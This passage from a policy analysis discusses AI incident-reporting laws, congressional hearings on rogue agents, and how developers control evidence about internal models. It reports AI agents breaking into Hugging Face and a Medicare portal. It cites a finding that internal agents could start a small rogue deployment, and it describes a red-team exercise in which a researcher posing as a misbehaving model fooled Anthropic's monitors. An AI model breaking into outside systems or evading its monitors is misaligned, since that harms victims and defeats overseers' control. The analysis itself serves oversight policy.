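The path from Bommasani and colleagues' report to the bill is unusually easy to trace because committee staff documented it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, sets passages of the report beside the clauses they support. For example, the report recommended mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, and the bill required developers to report incidents and allowed the public to do so.

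The staff also warned that other decision-makers might overlook serious risks because the bill, as it stood, let only the attorney general see the incident reports. Wiener agreed to add a yearly public summary and to let the attorney general share reports with the Legislature. He also accepted a duty to report when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds, and annual audits from 2030, which the report's case for independent assessment supported.

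By September, much of this was no longer in the bill. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), explains that amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Stolen or altered weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable only after death or injury |
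| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

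The change to the loss-of-control clause matters most here. The July version of the bill might well have made the attack reportable, because Hugging Face presumably had to spend money dealing with it. The Legislature removed that possibility about ten months before the attack. An earlier version of Wiener's own bill had at least partly covered the gap he later called a mistake.

Both sides of the debate over the bill used the report. Anthropic supported the September version and praised it for putting the report's principle of "trust but verify" into practice, although the audit requirement had just been removed. Business groups quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, since a small company can build a dangerous model. The final bill still included such a threshold, five times higher than the one in the July version.

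Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, 104 days after the report. The report may not have been decisive, since New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act in June without commissioning anything similar. That version even included independent audits, according to the committee's July analysis. The report probably mattered most to Newsom, who had vetoed one bill for lack of evidence and could not easily make the same objection to a bill based on evidence from his own experts. In Kingdon's terms, the report affected the political stream more than the problem stream.

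### The hearing on rogue agents

Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents on 30 September 2026, 76 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It took place in a subcommittee whose official subjects are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Hawley used the subcommittees he chaired, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's observation that people who want to change a policy often look for whichever committee will take it up.

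He invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI noted that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before. Altman later declined an invitation in Australia too. The senators heard from Chris Painter of METR, which had investigated the attack, and from Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement.

The senators considered the same incidents but drew different conclusions. Hawley treated an AI agent as a product and wanted its maker held liable for reckless design. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried about falling behind China. Ashley Moody asked about information sharing and incident reporting, while Andy Kim doubted that voluntary commitments were enough. Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models.

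The witnesses disagreed more about the remedy than about the facts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recommended placing evaluators inside AI companies during development, and wanted developers to preserve the reasoning that agents write down as they work. Paul Ohm, a law professor, thought existing consumer protection and injury law could apply to many cases. He also encouraged Congress to make developers liable even when nobody can prove they were careless.

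Two weeks earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders that attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they were asking for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year before. Several other bipartisan efforts had appeared in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the companies' products. But the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and President Trump dismissed the urgency. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

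AP reported that by 4 December several bills and drafts were circulating, but members of Congress had not agreed on what a final law should contain. They were still divided over whether federal rules should override state ones. A September poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, so public opinion was not the main obstacle.

The attack brought the problem to Congress, but almost five months later it had not produced a law. This is compatible with Birkland's theory, because he never claimed that a focusing event is enough to produce one, and the Exxon Valdez law took well over a year. In Kingdon's theory, the political stream matters, and it will change in January 2027 when Democrats take control of Congress. Hassan will then chair the homeland security committee and gain the power to call hearings, which Hawley will lose.

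### What the federal bills would tell Congress

The main reporting bills were already in draft before the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned its core into a bill and introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors. This took only seven weeks, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Most of the work must have been done before OpenAI admitted the attack, although the bill looks like a response because it was introduced two days afterwards.

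| Bill | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident, including loss of control without injury | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; the police if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours for the police | Yearly anonymous totals, first due by 1 January 2028 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evasion of human control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, and some near misses | The Secretary of Commerce | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Notice to ten leaders and chairs within 48 hours for urgent reports |
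| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | No incident trigger; developers supply material for government tests | The Energy Department | None for incidents | A plan for permanent oversight that draws on the tests |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows the four kinds of critical safety incident from California's SB 53 but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause injury. Like SB 53, it does not define "loss of control". The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not wait until it had finished its investigation, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

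State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. Members of Congress would have no such right, though the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says Congress would receive every emergency order suspending or restricting a model. It also says the bill's clause on state rules targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. California's legislators could therefore lose the yearly incident summary they are due under SB 53, even if their attorney general receives the federal reports.

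The FRONTIER Act would do better on audit findings. At least every six months, independent examiners of the very largest developers would have to send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. However, the bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee who used the bill's public reporting channel might lose her job.

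Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the only one of the three bills under which members would quickly learn about a particular incident. It also covers near misses if the danger was serious and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm, which closely resembles the AI Incident Database's test for near harm. The Commerce Department would first have to decide which models the law covers.

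Suppose both reporting bills had been in force in August 2026, covered OpenAI's model and treated the Medicare breach as reportable. OpenAI had written up the case by 12 August, so under the FRONTIER Act Commerce would have heard by 15 August. Congress might not have learned of the breach until January 2028, and then only as one anonymous event in a total. Under Moran's bill, Commerce would have heard by 19 August. If its officials had judged that the unfixed security flaw in the website posed an ongoing risk of serious harm, congressional leaders would have known by 21 August, 20 days before Services Australia received its email. Neither bill's reporting clause would have required anyone to tell Australia.

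Moran's list of recipients includes the chairs of the science, commerce, energy and intelligence committees, but not those of homeland security and judiciary, whose subcommittees held the two hearings described above. It also leaves out the senior minority member of every committee. For less urgent cases, the bill gives the Commerce Department 30 days to inform Congress. Read literally, that deadline covers only follow-up reports, so an incident that never needed a follow-up might not reach Congress.

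In return for fast reporting, the bill would stop governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to prevent danger or enforce the reporting duty. Victims could still sue using evidence from other sources. This is a version of the safe harbour that GovAI proposed. The bill might leave Commerce with good evidence that a safeguard is weak but little power to act until the danger was serious.

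A separate "kill switch" bill from Ted Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency would decide which incidents count. Companies that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

None of these bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also assigned to the science committee. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* confirms that Moran introduced the reporting bill, but AP lists compulsory incident reporting only as an idea still under discussion. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was still waiting for a vote a year after its introduction,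 and Hawley's liability bill was only a plan when he held his hearing. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Vivid cases and neglected problems

Critics of this way of making law can point out that vivid cases are a biased sample. Suppose that 1,000 people lose benefits because of a faulty algorithm and ten people suffer a frightening attack by an agent. If each lost benefit has a 0.1% chance of reaching a legislator and each attack has a 30% chance, legislators will hear of one lost benefit and three attacks. They may reasonably conclude that attacks are the more common problem, when they are a hundred times rarer. (The numbers are invented.)

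Statistics do not easily offset the influence of one person's story. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people the chance to donate up to $5 to fight hunger. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have weakened the effect of the story. The donors were university students, not legislators with staff to advise them, but a committee that hears from a parent and then sees a table of rates may react similarly.

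The opposing view is that legislators ignore nearly everything, so a biased sample is better than none. The parents' testimony supports this. Chatbot companies had far more data than the families did, but OpenAI published its estimate of users in distress only after the families testified. If the Senate had waited for reliable rates, it might have waited years, because nobody outside the companies could calculate them.

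SB 53 shows that a legislature can act without a vivid case, at least when a governor has asked for evidence and an experienced legislator has a bill ready. But without one, the bill lost its duty to report incidents in which an agent breaks into a company and injures no one. In September 2025 nobody could point to such an incident, so opponents could present the duty as an unnecessary burden. A year later the argument for it was obvious, and Newsom was asking for proposals to restore something like it.

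A vivid case can therefore determine when a law passes without supplying its contents. Legislators had drafted the federal reporting bills before the attack gave their colleagues a reason to read them. A bill written after a single event is more likely to fit only that event. Committee staff can reduce this risk by asking every witness who presents a striking case how many similar cases there are and who holds the records that would show this. For frontier AI, a developer will usually hold those records.

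## What changes when a few developers hold most of the evidence

Several accounts of an AI incident may all rest on the same records. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials could read reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, and senators later heard METR's Chris Painter testify. But only OpenAI could have had a full record of its agents' reasoning, and the only separate record was Hugging Face's own. METR and Redwood presumably depended on what OpenAI had kept and was willing to share, and Painter drew on METR's work.

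### One set of logs behind several channels

| Channel | Who informs the authority | What only the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Company report | The developer | All of it |
| Commissioned audit | An auditor | Logs, internal documents and answers from staff |
| Expert testimony | A researcher or evaluator | The records behind any claim about internal models |
| Safety-institute test | Government scientists | Unreleased models |
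| Covert test of a public product | A body such as GAO | Nothing |
| Victim's report | The organisation that was attacked | Which model was responsible, and what it was trying to do |

The calculation about parallel channels in the Medicare case dealt with events that never get through. Shared records also make an all-clear less reassuring. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's agents have broken into an outside system. She asks the developer, its auditor and an expert witness, and all three report that they found nothing. If each of them searched separately and would miss a real break-in 20% of the time, the chance of all three missing it is 0.8% (0.2³), and she can lower her estimate from 50% to below 1%. If all three relied on one search of the developer's logs, with the same 20% error rate, her estimate should fall only to about 17%. She would have reached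 that figure after hearing from the developer alone. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that nobody reports a break-in that didn't happen.)

An auditor who reads the developer's logs may notice that staff misread an entry or dismissed a break-in as a harmless test. But she can't find an event that the developer never recorded, or one in transcripts she never received.

The channels that depend least on developers also provide the least information about developers' internal models. GAO could test only chatbots that were on sale, and the UK AI Security Institute gets unreleased models only if developers agree.

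### Models that never go on sale

Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper examined the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as they stood in January 2026. They concluded that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, because the systems get none of the outside attention that public products do. OpenAI never meant to release the model that got into the Medicare portal, and Australian officials had no way to know that it existed.

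Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Developers may also let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models.

A power to demand information is of little use to a regulator who doesn't know whom to ask or what to ask about. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. To show that the law covers a system, a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into it and what the company does with it. But the regulator may be unable to demand those facts without first showing that the law applies. The four sets of rules solve only parts of this problem:

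- *New York* makes large developers register and renew the registration every two years. The register identifies companies, but not the models they use internally.
- *California* has no register. Large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, without the test results behind them. They must also review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a word the law does not define.
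- *The EU* requires a detailed report when a model goes on the market. A developer that builds a model into a system for its own use has arguably put it on the market, but nobody has tested that reading. Otherwise the AI Office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures.
- *The Hawley–Blumenthal bill* would let the government request code, training data and weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

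Internal models also change between reports. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model could be far more capable, but if the company considered each change too small to matter, the state would not learn about the changes until the next summary.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it robust enough to survive a determined effort to shut it down. No regulator could have reached this conclusion from the summaries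 that companies file.

### What outsiders lack, and what developers could disclose

Bengio and colleagues write that developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and how their models did in internal tests. They have some good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and security. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking, for example, whether a company removed material about biological threats from the training data, which can keep a model from learning it. Researchers who doubt a result can often repeat the experiment, but few can afford to do that here because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

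Companies that build products on a developer's model have some evidence of their own. Bengio and colleagues point out that a fault in one model can affect every product that relies on it. A regulator might therefore receive separate reports from a bank, a hospital and a school that all have the same cause. Developers, the companies that use their models and the companies that run the computers share information inconsistently, so they might all miss the common fault.

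Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of disclosures about internal models, covering their capabilities, their uses, the safeguards and the company's own rules. They would give priority to four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
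3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A developer would answer the questions every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. It would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. The fourth question is probably the most useful to a regulator because the answer is a number. If human experts reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, the regulator would know to ask about the drop.

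Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models, but they did not estimate that cost. Disclosure also carries risks. For example, a company that reveals how much computing power it devotes to internal research may prompt competitors to speed up their own research.

The main weakness is that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because the written record could be used against them later. But that can happen only if somebody discovers the truth, and for an internal model the chance of discovery (*q* in the forwarding rule) may be close to zero.

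### Anthropic's draft bill

A frontier developer can report incidents, commission audits, testify to legislators and draft laws. In 2026 Anthropic told the US government about its model's visa applications, let METR review one of its risk assessments, sent Dave Orr to testify to the Australian parliament and circulated a draft federal bill. Each is reasonable in itself, since legislators should consult people who know the technology before writing rules. But a company that helps define a reportable incident also influences what it will have to report and what its auditor will check.

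On 16 October Politico revealed that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. The company had published the ideas behind it in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" (an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill) would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

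The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal body could suspend a model.

Requiring evaluators to inform the government directly would be an improvement on Illinois, where the auditor's report goes to the developer. But the 72-hour deadline would run from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator who discovered an imminent danger on the second day of a six-week assessment could wait 43 days to report it. Lesser findings, such as several weeks without working monitors, would not trigger the duty. Under the rival FRONTIER Act, the government would receive every assessment of the very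 largest developers at the same time as the developers do.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but also "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the government itself halt the deployment of dangerous models, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out.

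Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the company's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority ...". That is slightly unfair, because the framework accepts a limited override if federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposes, but the draft does not seem to meet that standard. One option in the framework would let an agency act against a developer that skipped an evaluation or gave the evaluator too little access. Under the draft, as the press describes it, the government could block a model only to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

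(Overriding state law is not peculiar to Anthropic's bill. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.)

The definition of an incident may matter as much as the power to suspend a model. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, which California does not. But like California, it would make loss of control reportable only if someone is killed or injured. Anthropic published the framework a month before the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. If the bill uses the same definition, developers would probably not have to report a similar attack to the federal government, and states might lose the power to close the gap themselves, which California's officials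 proposed doing in November. The bill could still change. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) described it on 5 November as an early, private draft.

### How developers influence the rules

Political scientists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this could happen in the United States. The experts were mainly worried about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting as a means of influence, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine *information management*, which includes controlling what policymakers learn. The study recorded experts' opinions before California, New York and Illinois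 passed their laws, and it did not measure how often companies got what they wanted.

Since then, developers have moved from commenting on rules to proposing them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders, and proposed writing the main state laws into federal law.

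Those state laws were close to what companies already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that modest bills modelled on industry practice had become law while the strictest had failed. Corporate capture of the process would explain this pattern, but so might cautious legislators choosing, without any lobbying, bills they know companies can comply with.

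A trade group's proposals can also make it hard to tell what a member company wants. TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, proposed a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards exist. Anthropic's own submission did not mention overriding state law, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. A legislator who hears from a trade group should ask which members support its position.

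One report, if true, suggests that Anthropic had considerable influence over a Senate AI safety bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who considered the bill, by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, later relayed a claim by Punchbowl's unnamed sources that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. It is unclear from the brief item whether Anthropic found the bill too strict or too weak, so the item is better evidence that the company had influence than that it used this influence to weaken the rules.

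### What developers tell each other

Developers also exchange information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI.

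Sharing information between developers could stop a warning from staying inside one company, as United's did before the TWA crash. Engineers may also describe a weakness more frankly to engineers at other companies than to a regulator that could fine their employer.

But when the forum announced the agreement, its members did not include xAI, the Chinese developers or most smaller companies. They also did not include the organisations that AI agents attack, or the hospitals and banks that use the models. An agreement between companies also gives regulators no right to see what the companies exchange. If all six members learned of the same flaw through the forum, a regulator who later heard about it from each of them might wrongly conclude that each had discovered it independently.

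### Why it helps to have only a few developers

Relying on a handful of companies has advantages too. A regulator can learn five companies' systems well, meet their engineers and notice when one of them stops reporting. Few companies could pay for a log review like OpenAI's, which cost more than $500,000 a day. If a thousand small developers ran equally capable agents, most might never discover a break-in. When a criminal runs a publicly available model on his own computer, there may be no company with logs to search.

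Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that AI hardware is concentrated too, with most computing power in relatively few large data centres and almost all advanced chips made by a small number of factories. Barnett wants governments to be able to halt AI development, a far more drastic aim than collecting incident reports, but knowing where the chips are also gives a government a better idea of which companies to question. This advantage may not last, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, by the estimates Barnett cites.

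With so few companies, a government can also place inspectors inside them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does at nuclear plants. As a rough illustration, four inspectors at each of five developers, at $400,000 a year per inspector, would cost $8 million a year. OpenAI spent about that much on 16 days of its log review.

Anthropic tried something similar in early 2026, when a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). He disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very difficult to do the same, because they do their hard thinking in readable text. An auditor who had only read Anthropic's monitoring policy would not have learned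 how easily the researcher beat the monitors or why current models would struggle to.

An *embedded evaluator* like this one still depends on the host's goodwill if the arrangement is voluntary. METR acknowledged this in its report on the four companies. The companies could not veto the final text, but each could redact information about itself or leave the project without public notice before approving what METR could disclose. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

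A law could prevent evaluations from ending silently and let evaluators report directly to a regulator. Even then, evaluators might adopt the developer's views or hope to work there one day. Regulators could rotate them between companies, though each evaluator would then need time to learn a new system. In its framework, Anthropic suggests other safeguards, including random assignment, pooled funding and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a developer.

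### Getting evidence from somewhere else

Keeping logs longer is the simplest remedy, but it preserves only the developer's own evidence. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the 50 petabytes that OpenAI searched would cost $1 million a month, the same as two days of searching them. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback than the expense. To limit it, a law could require developers to keep records for several years of what agents did on outside systems, but delete ordinary conversations much sooner.

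Direct access lets someone other than the developer choose what to examine. An inspector who can run her own searches may find what the company's search missed, although she still can't find what the company never recorded. But the government would need people who understand the systems, and each additional person with access increases the risk that secrets or model weights leak. Kwon and Casper suggest combining continuous records with periodic inspections, which would need fewer staff than permanent supervision.

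Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many models run on, could supply records that the developer does not control. They can see how much computing power a customer uses and record when the customer's machines connect to an outside address. Kwon and Casper mention cumulative computing power as a possible trigger for regulation, and a regulator could check a developer's figure against a cloud company's bills. But a connection to a government website looks much the same whether the agent is reading a public table or breaking in. Cloud companies would also have to retain more data about all their customers, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI. They are also not always independent, since Google runs its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in other frontier developers.

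Victims have the most independent evidence. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, already requires many important organisations to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A similar rule could require victims to say whether an AI agent might have been involved. This would burden organisations that had done nothing wrong, and some would report nothing because, like Services Australia, they hadn't noticed the intrusion.

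Developers could reduce that problem by notifying every organisation whose systems their agents had entered without permission. Each victim could then compare the developer's account with its own logs, if it still had them. Notification would embarrass developers and probably lead to some lawsuits.

An agency that received reports from both developers and victims could also estimate the total number of break-ins from how many appeared in both sets of reports. It would have to leave out victims who had learned of the break-in from the developer, and Hugging Face is one of the few known victims that would remain.
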